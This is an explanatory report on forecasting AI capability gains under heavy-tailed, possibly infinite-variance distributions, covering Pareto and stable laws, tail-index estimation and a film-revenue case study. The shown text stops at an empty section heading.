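# Forecasting AI capability gains when outcomes may have infinite variance

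## What infinite variance means for a forecast

A common way to forecast AI progress is to average how much each new model improved on the one before and expect the next gains to be close to that average. Some forecasters instead fit a least-squares trend, which is the straight line through past results with the smallest sum of squared errors. Both methods base their error bars on the scatter of past results. In this report, "mean-based extrapolation" refers to both methods.

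The approach suits quantities that cluster around a typical value. American men average about 180 cm in height, and almost nobody is twice or half as tall. Town populations vary far more. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) notes that the average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. That figure is of little use for most purposes, because a large share of the population lives in cities several orders of magnitude bigger. Film revenues are also uneven, with a few hits earning much of the money. For the most unequal quantities of this kind, the variance, from which forecasters compute their error bars, may be infinite. Whether AI outcomes are like heights or like film revenues is an open question, and the answer may differ between test scores, training runs and money.

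### The terms

A probability distribution assigns a chance to every range of values a quantity could take, and each observed value is a draw from it. The mean of a distribution is the average that its draws approach in the long run, if they approach one. The average of a particular list of draws is the sample mean, which can be far from the distribution's mean. The median is the value that half of all draws exceed. The variance is the average squared distance of draws from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Because the distances are squared, one draw a hundred units from the mean adds as much to the sum of squares as ten thousand draws one unit away.

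A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Under an exponential tail, every further step of, say, ten units cuts the chance of going higher by the same factor, so very large values soon become practically impossible. The simplest distribution with a much slower decline is the Pareto distribution, which the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe wealth. It has a minimum value m, and above that minimum

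P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

Under a power law, each doubling of x, rather than each fixed increase, cuts the probability of exceeding x by the same factor. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. More often, as Clauset and colleagues point out, it holds only above some threshold, so that P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−α) for large x.

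The log-normal distribution is the main alternative. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Log-normal quantities arise when many independent factors multiply together. The distribution is heavy-tailed and can be extremely lopsided, but its variance is always finite.

### A forecaster with ten past gains

A Pareto distribution with minimum m = 1 and α = 1.5 has a mean of αm/(α − 1) = 1.5/0.5 = 3. Its median solves x^(−1.5) = 1/2, which gives 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. A draw exceeds 3 with probability 3^(−1.5), or about 19%, so about 81% of draws fall below the mean.

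The tail has the same shape at every level. A draw passes 10 with probability 10^(−1.5), which is 3.2%. A draw that has passed 10 has the same 3.2% chance of passing 100, and one that has passed 100 has the same chance of passing 1,000. Draws above any level average three times that level. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a technical book, contrasts this with the normal distribution, where draws beyond four standard deviations average only about four.

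Suppose AI gains came from this distribution and a forecaster who doesn't know the distribution has seen ten of them. A well-spread sample, with one value from the middle of each tenth of the distribution, would be 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 7.4. The sample mean is 2.3 and the sample standard deviation is 1.9. If the forecaster treats the gains as roughly normal, 10 is about four standard deviations above the mean, and the forecaster would give a gain above 10 a chance of less than one in 20,000, when the true chance is one in 32.

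The sample mean is also too low, which is typical of lists this short. Draws above 10 contribute almost a third of the true mean of 3, but 73% of ten-draw lists contain none, and those lists average about 2.1. In the remaining lists the sample mean is often too high, sometimes far too high. Adding an eleventh gain of 30 to the ten above would double the sample mean to 4.8 and raise the standard deviation from 1.9 to 8.5, even though the underlying process had not changed.

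Trend lines have the same problem, since least squares gives the most weight to the largest errors. The Gauss–Markov theorem, which justifies the method, assumes finite variance. When the variance is infinite, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, the true value of R², the usual measure of fit, is zero, but any finite sample gives a higher value, which makes the fit look better than it is.

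### Which averages exist

A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its tail index α is above 1, and a finite variance only if α is above 2. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates exponents for a dozen quantities, and their tail indices include some below and some above each threshold. The paper reports the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, while the table below lists α.

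| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Estimated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | finite | finite | US sales of bestselling books (2.5) |
| above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite | US city populations (1.3), phone calls received in a day (1.2) |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite | intensity of wars (0.8), intensity of solar flares (0.8) |

These are estimates, and Newman regards some of the fits as unconfirmed. The book data, for instance, span little more than a factor of ten.

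Any list of real measurements has a finite variance, but the distribution they come from can have an infinite one. In the α = 1.5 example, draws up to 100 contribute 27 to the average squared value, draws up to 10,000 contribute 297, and draws up to a million contribute 2,997. This contribution grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Newman makes the equivalent point about an infinite mean. A single experiment always gives a finite average, but over many repetitions the average must occasionally be enormous, so the average from one experiment is not a reliable guide to the next.

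When α is between 1 and 2, the sample mean still approaches the true mean, but very slowly, and sums of many draws approach a non-normal stable distribution. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) considers a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.13, the value behind the "80/20 rule" (a fifth of the cases hold four fifths of the total). It calculates that a forecaster would need 10^14 observations to gain as much reliability as 30 observations give under a normal distribution. When α is 1 or below, there is no finite mean to approach, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, treats the averages of such variables as unpredictable.

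### Infinite variance and a misleading mean are different claims

Arguments about heavy tails often conflate infinite variance, which concerns the far end of the distribution, with the claim that the mean is a poor guide. The mean can be a poor guide even when the variance is finite, either because most outcomes fall far from it or because nobody can estimate it from the available data.

A distribution with finite variance can have a less representative mean than one with infinite variance. Taleb and colleagues plot a log-normal with a large spread, whose variance is finite, in which 85% of draws fall below the mean and the median is 13% of the mean. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, whose variance is infinite, 81% of draws fall below the mean and the median is 53% of it. Their rule of thumb is to treat any variable with α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice, even though the variance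 is finite when α is between 2 and 2.5.

Every measurable quantity has some upper limit (a war cannot kill more people than there are), so strictly speaking none has infinite variance. But if the example distribution stops at 10,000, its variance is finite, at about 288, and its mean falls only from 3 to 2.97. The standard deviation is 17, nearly six times the mean. A forecaster with ten observed gains is no better off, because a sample of ten would almost never have included a value above 10,000 anyway. Infinite variance should therefore be taken to mean that a power law with α below 2 describes the quantity up to a ceiling far beyond anything in the data.

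A symmetric heavy-tailed distribution with α = 1.5 has infinite variance, but its mean equals its median and describes the middle of the distribution well. The sample mean is still a noisy estimate of that middle, and the sample median is much better. This case matters less for AI, where revenues and gains in a record cannot fall below zero and the long tail is on one side.

Whether the mean is a poor guide also depends on what the forecast is for. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that anyone who asks for a single number should say in advance how they will score it, or which feature of the distribution they want. The best answer is the mean if the penalty for a miss grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error. In the example distribution, the mean is 3 and the median is 1.59. But when the variance is infinite, the expected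 squared error is infinite for every number the forecaster could give, so it can't be used to rank forecasts. *Prediction and estimation of random variables with infinite mean or variance* (2023) avoids this problem by transforming the variable before measuring the error. When the mean is finite and the variance is infinite, one such transformation makes the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) the best predictor. In the example it is 1.67, close to the median.

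The median is still not the right forecast for everybody. An investor who holds a hundred stakes, each with a payoff from the example distribution, should expect 300 in total, but a hundred times the median is only 159. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues that a statistic that hardly moves when an extreme value arrives may be stable only because it is uninformative about extremes. Exceedance probabilities, the chances that an outcome passes a stated threshold, are disputed in a similar way. They exist whether or not the variance is finite, and forecasters can estimate them fairly well. Taleb and colleagues reply that people are affected by the size of an outcome, not its probability, and that small errors in the probability can turn into large errors in the payoff. The threshold probability may be just what someone needs to decide whether a safety rule should apply above a given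 capability level, but it omits most of what someone insuring against the damage needs to know, which is how large the damage could be.

### What a single draw would be in AI

The question needs a definite meaning of "one draw", and it is a different one for each kind of AI outcome.

Capability measures are the numbers that researchers use to track how able AI models are, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Here one draw is the amount by which a new record beats the old one. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) treats records this way, using a model borrowed from competitive video-game playing. The model implies that at most one improvement in fifty exceeds an order of magnitude, a limit not far below the one in 32 of the α = 1.5 example. Gains on a score out of 100 cannot have infinite variance, since none can exceed 100 points, but gains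 on a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, might.

For training runs, one draw is the final result of a single run. A developer can train the same model on the same data with the same settings and change only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. This is the closest AI comes to repeated draws from one distribution. Records are further from it because each comes from a different year, with different computing power and different people at work, so what looks like a long tail may partly be a trend that sped up.

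For economic returns, one draw is the revenue or profit that one model or one firm earns. These returns resemble film returns most closely, so it is most tempting here to assume infinite variance without checking.

In all three cases, whether the variance is finite depends on how the largest few values behave, and the Hill estimator, the standard estimate of the tail index, uses only those values. A list of a few dozen AI records contains a handful of them at most, and a widely spread log-normal looks much like a Pareto over such a short range. Clauset and colleagues warn that even with good data one can rarely be certain that a quantity follows a power law; a test can show at most that the observations are consistent with one.

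## Stable distributions: how averages behave and how tails are estimated

Forecasters who extrapolate from the average of past gains assume that random variation in those gains cancels out. When the variance is finite, the central limit theorem justifies this assumption and gives the rate at which the variation cancels. A more general version of the theorem covers infinite variance and gives the much slower rate at which averages converge when the mean is finite.

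### Two limit theorems

Take n independent draws from one distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and let S be their sum. The ordinary central limit theorem concerns the rescaled sum

(S − n·m) / (s·√n).

If S is the sum of n independent draws from a distribution with mean m and finite standard deviation s, then the distribution of (S − n·m)/(s·√n) approaches the standard normal as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. S typically differs from n·m by about s·√n, so the sample mean, S/n, typically differs from m by about s/√n.

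The theorem requires a finite s. The generalised central limit theorem drops that requirement. If a(n)·S − b(n) approaches a limiting distribution for some multipliers a(n) and shifts b(n), and the limit is not a single fixed value, then it must be a stable distribution. *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (Mandelbrot, 1963) gives the condition for a limit other than the normal. Far from the centre, the right and left tails must keep a steady proportion to each other, and their combined probability must fall like a power law with α below 2. The limit then has the same α as the draws, and the spread of the sums grows like n^(1/α) instead of √n. Some distributions meet neither this condition nor the one for a normal limit, and their sums never take on a fixed shape.

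The ordinary central limit theorem applies to a log-normal distribution and to a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5. A Pareto distribution with α = 2 has infinite variance, but its sums still approach the normal, though their spread grows slightly faster than √n.

Both theorems assume that the draws are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. In *Models for Heavy-tailed Asset Returns*, Borak, Misiorek and Weron (2010) list three reasons why sums of market decisions might not look normal, alone or in combination: infinite variance, a distribution that differs between draws, and dependence between draws. Non-normal sums alone are therefore weak evidence of infinite variance, especially for AI records, which come from different years and build on one another.

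### The four parameters

A distribution is stable if the sum of two independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from a stretch and a shift. The stretch is 2^(1/α), which is 1.41 for the normal distribution and 1.59 for α = 1.5. At α = 1 it is 2, so the average of two draws, or of a million, is exactly as spread out as one draw.

Four numbers fix a stable distribution. The tail index α lies between 0 and 2, and α = 2 gives the normal. The skewness β runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the distribution is symmetric, and at 1 only the right tail follows a power law. The scale σ sets the width. The location μ sets the position, and it equals the mean when α is above 1. Only three members of the family have a simple formula for their density: the normal, the Cauchy distribution (α = 1, β = 0) and the Lévy distribution (α = 0.5, β = 1). All of them have a formula for the characteristic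 function, which is the average value of e^(itX) for each number t and which contains the same information as the density. For α other than 1 its logarithm is

−σ^α·|t|^α·[1 − i·β·sign(t)·tan(πα/2)] + i·μ·t.

Gains that cannot fall below zero have no left tail, so if their variance is infinite, their sums approach a stable distribution with β = 1. For α between 1 and 2, a draw from such a distribution falls below the mean with probability 1/α, which is two thirds at α = 1.5 and 91% at α = 1.1. The previous section's forecaster, with ten past gains, usually had a sample mean that was too low. With ten million gains from the same distribution, the sample mean would still be too low two times in three, though by a smaller margin.

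### Cotton prices

Paul Lévy described the stable family in a 1925 textbook. The Cauchy distribution is older and came up in an 1853 dispute over least squares, when the statistician Bienaymé objected that it is unreasonable to minimise a sum of squared errors whose expected value is infinite.

Benoit Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM and Harvard, introduced stable distributions to economics. *The Pareto-Levy Law and the Distribution of Income* recommended them as a model of incomes, and in his 1963 paper he turned to prices. The standard model, which Louis Bachelier proposed in 1900, treated successive price changes as independent draws from a normal distribution, but real prices had far more large changes than this model predicts.

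Mandelbrot took three sets of cotton prices: daily closing prices in New York for 1900–1905, a daily US index for 1944–58, and mid-month New York prices for 1880–1940. He measured each change as the logarithm of the ratio between successive prices. For rises and falls separately, he plotted the share of changes larger than u against u, with both axes logarithmic. On this plot, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, and rescaling the changes moves the curve sideways without altering its shape. All six curves had nearly the same shape, that of a stable distribution with α = 1.7 and β near 0.

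The agreement between daily and monthly changes is the best part of this evidence. A monthly change is the sum of twenty or thirty daily changes, so if daily changes had a finite variance, monthly changes should have looked noticeably more normal than daily ones, but they did not.

The case has gaps, though. Mandelbrot judged the fit by eye. The argument also requires daily changes to be independent, which means the constant c in the monthly tail should equal the daily constant times the number of trading days in a month. If cotton traded seven days a week in 1900, as Mandelbrot reported, the ratio should have been about 30, but it was measured at 18. Clark (1971) proposed a rival explanation for cotton futures, in which prices follow a normal process that runs faster on some days than on others. Mixing fast and slow days also produces many extreme changes, but the variance can be finite.

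### How slowly an average settles

For α between 1 and 2, the sum of n draws differs from its expected value by an amount that grows like n^(1/α). The error of the sample mean is this amount divided by n, so it shrinks like n^(1/α − 1). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data.

| Tail index α | Error of the mean shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
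|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | n^(−0.50) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.7 | n^(−0.41) | 5.4 times | 270 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.20) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

At α = 1.7 the penalty is mild. Close to 1 it is so severe that collecting more data is pointless in practice.

These rates describe large samples, and the error shrinks more slowly in small ones. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates the error at realistic sample sizes, using the average absolute error because the standard deviation may not exist. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, its figures imply that averaging 30 draws leaves 41% of the error of a single draw and averaging 100 leaves 29%, compared with 18% and 10% for a normal distribution.

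Even when the variance is finite, averages of heavy-tailed data converge more slowly at first than averages of normal data. The rates in Taleb's own table imply that it takes about 60 Pareto draws with α = 3 to match the reliability of 30 normal draws. Taleb gives the number as 543, but that comes from a shortcut formula that overshoots. A forecaster who checked only that the variance was finite, then used the textbook formula, would collect about half the data needed.

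For α between 1 and 2, the sample average converges to the mean, because the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, a monograph on insurance and disaster losses, incorrectly write that it does not converge however many samples one takes. They are right that the variance of the average is infinite for every n, so no sample is long enough to rule out a large error.

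When α is 1 or below, there is no finite mean, and the sample average tends to climb as data accumulate. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this by repeatedly drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and computing 1/U, which gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1. In their run of 1,000 draws, the moving average drifted upwards as if there were a trend over time, although the process had not changed. They then plotted the moving average of US property damage from natural disasters for 2000 to 2008, which also rose. When they shuffled the same figures into random order, each shuffle gave a different curve, so the rise could have been a real trend or chance. Anyone who notices that the average AI gain is rising could easily run the same check.

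### The largest draw, and a variance that keeps growing

The sum is unreliable because of its largest term. Among n draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 1.5, the largest has a median of about 28 when n is 100, about 590 when n is 10,000, and about 12,800 when n is a million. Both the largest draw and the error of the sum grow like n^(1/α). The largest draw therefore shrinks as a share of the total, from roughly 9% at n = 100 to 2% at n = 10,000, but not as a share of the error. Mandelbrot cites the general result that, for infinite-variance draws, the ratio of the largest deviation to the total deviation does not tend to zero as n grows, and is close to one when the total is unusually large.

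Under a stable model with α below 2, unusually high total growth over a period usually comes from one enormous step among ordinary ones, whereas under a normal model it comes from most steps being a bit larger than usual.

Mandelbrot shows how this affects the estimate of a trend. Suppose we know α, β and σ, along with the growth in each of two successive half-periods, and want the most likely underlying rate. If the two halves show similar growth, the answer is close to their average, as it would be for normal draws. If they are very different, the likelihood has two peaks, one near the growth rate of each half. The average, which mean-based extrapolation always returns, is then a worse estimate than either half's growth rate, and we can't tell from the data which half to discard.

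The two largest draws are also often far apart. For a Pareto distribution, the chance that the largest value is at least twice the second largest is 2^(−α) whatever the sample size, or 50% at α = 1 and 35% at α = 1.5. For normal draws, Cooke and colleagues put the same chance at 23% with 10 observations, 1% with 50 and 0.2% with 100. Their example is hurricanes. Andrew was the costliest in US history, at $41.5 billion, until Katrina cost $91 billion in 2005.

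The sample variance behaves worse, because squaring halves the tail index. If X has α = 1.5, then X² has α = 0.75 and an infinite mean, so the average of the squares grows with the sample size like n^(2/α − 1). At α = 1.5, ten times as much data typically gives an average square 2.2 times as large. On average, the largest draw supplies at least a quarter of the sum of squares, however large the sample. The sample variance drifts down between extreme values and jumps when one arrives. Mandelbrot found this behaviour in the daily cotton data, where the average squared change did not settle towards any limit.

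Kurtosis, a common measure of how extreme the outliers are, is even less useful. It divides the average fourth power by the square of the average second power, and for infinite-variance data it grows in proportion to the sample size. The economist Paul Cootner had argued that stock prices move within bounds, citing as evidence that price changes had a much lower kurtosis over fourteen weeks than over one week. Mandelbrot replied that Cootner had about 250 weekly changes and only 18 fourteen-week ones, so the smaller sample would have given a lower kurtosis anyway.

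### Every real quantity has a ceiling

As the previous section noted, every measurable quantity has an upper limit, so its variance is finite. How much that matters in practice depends on how high the limit is. The table below shows the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 after removing all values above a limit.

| Ceiling | Mean | Average square | Standard deviation | Draws needed, without the ceiling, to expect one value above it |
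|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.70 | 27 | 4.4 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.97 | 297 | 17 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 3.00 | 2,997 | 55 | 1 billion |

Raising the ceiling a hundredfold multiplies the average square by about ten and hardly changes the mean. A forecaster must know the ceiling to state the variance, but a sample that has never come near the ceiling contains no information about it.

The last column also shows when the normal approximation from the ordinary central limit theorem becomes accurate. With a ceiling of 10,000, a few thousand draws would almost certainly have been the same without the ceiling, so their average behaves as if the variance were infinite. The approximation becomes good only with many more than a million draws. With a ceiling of 100, it becomes good after several thousand. Where the data are already close to the ceiling, as with scores near the top of a benchmark,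 the finite variance is the one to use.

Borak and colleagues describe models that use this compromise, called truncated and tempered stable distributions. These distributions resemble a stable distribution in the middle but have lighter tails far out, so their variance is finite. They also have an extra parameter for the point at which the tail starts to thin, and estimating it requires observations from around that point.

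### Estimating the tail index from the largest values

The oldest way to estimate α, fitting a straight line by least squares to a histogram on logarithmic axes, works badly. Clauset and colleagues tested two versions of it on 10,000 draws from a distribution with a true α of 1.5 and got estimates of 0.39 and 0.19. The error bars were 0.05 or smaller, so a user would have had no warning that the estimates were wrong. Maximum likelihood, which picks the value of α that makes the observed data most probable, gave 1.50.

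For a power-law tail, maximum likelihood is the same thing as the Hill estimator. The idea behind it is that if X follows a Pareto distribution above a threshold, the logarithm of X divided by the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. So the recipe is to sort the data, keep the k largest values, divide each by the next value down, take logarithms, average them, and invert the average:

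α̂ = k / [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)],

where X₁ is the largest value, X₂ the next, and so on. The standard error is about α/√k.

For the previous section's ten gains, k = 4 keeps 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 7.4 and puts the threshold at 1.7. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.16, 0.39, 0.72 and 1.47, which average 0.685 and give α̂ = 1.46. This estimate is close to the true 1.5 because the list was an idealised, evenly spread sample. The standard error is 0.73, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from 0 to 2.9 and covers infinite mean, infinite variance and finite variance. If an eleventh gain of 30 arrives, the estimate with k = 4 drops to 0.83, which implies an infinite mean rather than a finite mean with infinite variance.

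The user also has to choose k, and with it the threshold, which is difficult. If the threshold is too low, ordinary values distort the estimate. If it is too high, little data is left. Common practices are to plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch, or to take the top tenth of the data or the largest √n values. Clauset and colleagues instead fit a power law to the values above each possible threshold, measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), and keep the threshold with the smallest gap. In their simulations, estimates got worse quickly when the threshold was too low and only slowly when it was too high. The rule gave good results with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail. When the threshold is already known, they recommend at least 50.

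The formula for α returns a number for any data, so fitting α does not establish that the tail is a power law. Clauset and colleagues add two tests. For the goodness-of-fit test, the user simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, fits each in the same way, and rejects the power law if a tenth or fewer of them lie further from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs. The likelihood-ratio test compares the power law with a rival such as the log-normal and checks whether the difference in fit is larger than chance would produce.

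Tests seldom show which distribution a small sample came from. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and with 100 or fewer observations the goodness-of-fit test typically accepted a power law for all three.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice between a Pareto and a log-normal matters. Taleb considers many debates about it irrelevant, because a log-normal with a large spread makes averages almost as unreliable as a Pareto does. Clauset and colleagues argue that two curves that fit the data equally well can give very different probabilities for events beyond the data. For example, a Pareto with α = 1.5 and a log-normal can both give a 10% chance of exceeding 4.6 and a 1% chance of exceeding 21.5. The probability of a value above 100 is then less than three times as high under the Pareto, but the probability of a value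 above 1,000 is about 80 times as high. The choice can therefore often be ignored when averaging past gains, but not when estimating the chance of an unprecedented jump.

### Fitting a whole stable distribution

The alternative is to assume that the data follow a stable distribution and estimate all four of its parameters, as economists later did for film revenues. Borak and colleagues describe three estimation methods, and the faster ones are less accurate.

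J. Huston McCulloch's quantile method is the fastest. The user finds the values below which 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the data lie and computes two ratios:

v_α = (x₉₅ − x₅) / (x₇₅ − x₂₅)

v_β = (x₉₅ + x₅ − 2·x₅₀) / (x₉₅ − x₅).

The ratio v_α compares the width of the middle 90% of the data with the width of the middle half. It is 2.44 for a normal distribution and 6.31 for a Cauchy. The ratio v_β measures asymmetry. McCulloch's tables convert the two ratios into estimates of α and β, and similar tables give the scale and location. A single extreme value can't distort the estimates much, because the method ignores how large the top 5% of values are.

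Ioannis Koutrouvelis's regression method uses the characteristic function. For each of several values of t, the user averages cos(t·x) and sin(t·x) over the data. Cosines and sines never exceed 1, so these averages behave well even when the data have no variance or mean. If φ(t) is the resulting estimate of the characteristic function, then for a stable distribution

ln(−ln|φ(t)|²) = ln(2σ^α) + α·ln|t|.

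The left side is a straight line with slope α when plotted against ln|t|, and the line's height gives σ. A second regression, on the angle of φ(t), gives β and μ. The user then standardises the data with these estimates and repeats the procedure, usually no more than two or three times.

Maximum likelihood for the full stable distribution is the most accurate method, but also the slowest because a computer has to calculate the density numerically for every observation and every trial set of parameters. William DuMouchel made it workable in the 1970s by grouping the data into bins.

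### Where the estimates go wrong

All three stable methods work well if the data come from a stable distribution, but Borak and colleagues note that there is no standard, widely accepted test for that. DuMouchel (1983), in *Estimating the Stable Index α in Order to Measure Tail Thickness*, criticised researchers for fitting a stable distribution, finding α well below 2, and concluding that the variance was infinite. When the data are not stable, the fitted α is not a reliable measure of how fast the tail falls, because it depends mostly on the middle of the distribution. For example, a log-normal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 has v_α = 3.4, well above the normal's 2.44. McCulloch's tables would therefore give an α below 2, although every log-normal has a finite variance.

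DuMouchel also found that estimates of α do not follow the usual bell curve around the true value when the true α is 2. Ordinary error bars are therefore wrong at the boundary between finite and infinite variance. Dufour and Kurz-Kim (2010) cite this boundary as a reason to construct exact confidence intervals for limited samples.

The Hill estimator can also err in the opposite direction. In the 1990s, several studies of stock returns found tail indices around 3 and concluded that returns could not be stable. Weron, in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, tested this inference on simulated draws with a known α. The table gives the Hill estimates for samples of 10,000 draws.

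| True α | Hill estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5–1.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.8–2.9 |
| 1.95 | 4.4–4.6 |

A stable distribution with α near 2 looks almost normal in the middle. Its tail at first falls steeply, as a normal tail would, and reaches its true, slower rate only very far out, so estimates of α from the tail can be too high. For α = 1.8, the Hill plot was flat between k = 200 and k = 400, where a user would normally read off the estimate, and gave 2.85 there. Values close to 1.8 appeared only for k below 50. For α = 1.95, no choice of k gave the right value. With a million draws, Weron could recover α = 1.8 by using a few hundred of the largest values, under 0.04% of the sample. A different method, a straight-line fit to the far tail, still gave 2.02 for α = 1.95 after 100 million draws.

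Others have reported the same effect. Mandelbrot calculated in 1963 that small samples would overstate α whenever it was above about 1.5. McCulloch's *Measuring Tail Thickness to Estimate the Stable Index Alpha* (1997) showed that estimates above 2 are to be expected for stable distributions with α as low as 1.65. The threshold rule of Clauset and colleagues does not prevent this. In *On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations* (2011), a study of the Mexican stock index, their method gave an estimate of 2.14 for a simulated sample of 2,502 stable draws with α = 1.7.

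Neither a stable fit with α below 2 nor a Hill estimate above 2 establishes whether the variance is finite. Weron notes that the simulations show only that the published estimates could not rule out stable stock returns, not that returns are stable. The Hill estimator is much more reliable when α is 1.5 or less, so an estimate of 1.2 from a large sample is more informative than one of 1.9 or 2.5. *A Pareto Tail Plot Without Moment Restrictions* (Klar, 2024) offers a graphical check for a Pareto tail that works even for distributions without a finite mean.

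Even if none of these problems arises and the tail is an exact power law above a known threshold, the estimate of α still has a standard error of α/√k. For the estimate to lie two standard errors below 2, k must be at least (2α/(2 − α))².

| True α | Tail observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36 |
| 1.7 | about 130 |
| 1.8 | about 320 |
| 1.91 | about 1,800 |
| 1.95 | about 6,100 |

Even these numbers are too low, since with exactly that many observations the estimate would fall far enough below 2 only about half the time. They also count only tail observations. If the tail is the largest √n values, telling α = 1.91 from 2 takes more than three million observations in all. If the tail is the top tenth of the data, it takes about 18,000, and a list of thirty AI records has only three values in its top tenth.

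## Film revenues: the classic case for infinite variance

Film economists have had far more data than thirty records. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, De Vany and Walls (1999) analysed 2,015 films released in cinemas in the United States and Canada between 1984 and 1996, and concluded that box-office revenue has infinite variance.

In the paper's 1982–84 dollars, the average film earned $17.0 million and the median film $6.9 million. About 71% of films earned less than the average. A big budget did not guarantee success. *Waterworld* cost $175 million and opened on over 2,000 screens, but was down to 500 by its tenth week. *Home Alone*, with a much smaller budget and no stars, opened on just over 1,000 screens, passed 2,000 in its eighth week and earned nearly four times as much. De Vany and Walls counted half of box-office revenue as the studio's share and left out advertising, video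 and foreign sales. On that basis, the median film lost $3.8 million, and 78% of films did not cover their budgets.

### How success feeds on itself

People don't know whether they will like a film until they have seen it. Those who have seen it tell others, and those who have heard nothing look at what is popular. De Vany and Walls model this as a Bose–Einstein process, in which the chance that a film attracts more viewers depends on how many have already seen it. If one of two equally good films happens to fill more seats in its first week, it has a better chance of filling seats in the second. Cinemas, whose contracts let them keep or drop a film according to its takings, also give it more screens.

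In *Box-office champions, chaotic dynamics and herding*, the first part of the book *Hollywood Economics*, De Vany dates the decisive split between hits and other films to about the fourth week of a run. Until then, audiences mostly follow the box-office rankings. After that, word of mouth and growing revenues reinforce each other, and the gap widens at an accelerating pace. A film that falls behind has little time to recover, because films stayed in the weekly top fifty for an average of 5.7 weeks.

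The physicists Sinha and Pan, in *Blockbusters, Bombs and Sleepers*, make a good objection to the idea that word of mouth produces the heavy tail. In American data for 2004, opening-week revenues had a heavy tail with the same exponent as total revenues. If the tail is already there in the first week, later conversation between filmgoers can't produce it. Word of mouth may still explain the "sleepers", films that open quietly and grow, but these are uncommon.

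### What a tail index of 1.91 implies

De Vany and Walls estimated the tail by fitting a Pareto distribution, using maximum likelihood, to films that earned at least $40 million. The estimate, α = 1.91, implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. They then split the films by whether they had a star, meaning an actor, director, writer or producer on one of two industry lists of the most powerful or bankable people. The 326 films with a star had α = 1.72, and the rest had α = 2.26, which implies a finite variance. Star films earned more (a median of $32.5 million against $4.9 million) but also seemed to have a heavier tail.

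Their best-known conclusion is that revenue forecasts have "zero precision". In statistics, precision is the reciprocal of the variance, so an infinite variance gives a precision of zero. They add that this is a formal way of saying "anything can happen", but the mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong. Only an error bar computed from the variance becomes infinite. Under their fitted curve, nine out of ten films that pass $40 million finish below about $134 million, and a forecaster can state that range without using the variance.

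De Vany and Walls also argue that mean-variance analysis fails for films but that questions about probabilities remain well defined, and they work through two such questions.

One is the chance of a hit, which they define as revenue of at least $50 million. They fitted a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to all 2,015 films. Having a star was associated with a rise of about 13 percentage points in the chance of a hit, and being a sequel with a rise of 8. When they added whether the film opened on at least 2,000 screens and whether it ran for at least ten weeks, the star effect fell to about 4 points, while a wide opening was associated with a rise of 5.5 points and a long run with a rise of 7. They take the result for long runs as evidence that the audience decides a film's fate. But a long run is part of being a hit, and nobody knows how long a film will run when choosing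 which one to fund, so this version of the model is no use for forecasting.

The star effect also needs careful interpretation, as De Vany and Walls admit, because established stars get better projects and bigger budgets. *Empirical Generalizations on the Impact of Stars on the Economic Success* pools 61 studies, adds an analysis of 1,545 films, and finds that estimates of star power are strongly biased upwards when they ignore this selection.

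The other calculation estimates how likely a film that has already earned x is to go on earning. De Vany and Walls use f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the share of films that earn no more than x and f(x) is the density. Strictly, this is the rate, per extra dollar, at which films that have reached x stop earning. For a Pareto tail it equals α/x. With α = 1.91, about 3.8% of the films that reach $50 million stop before earning another $1 million, compared with about 1% of those that reach $200 million. A film that has earned $50 million has a 27% chance of doubling its revenue, as does one that has earned $100 million.

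### Is 1.91 really below 2?

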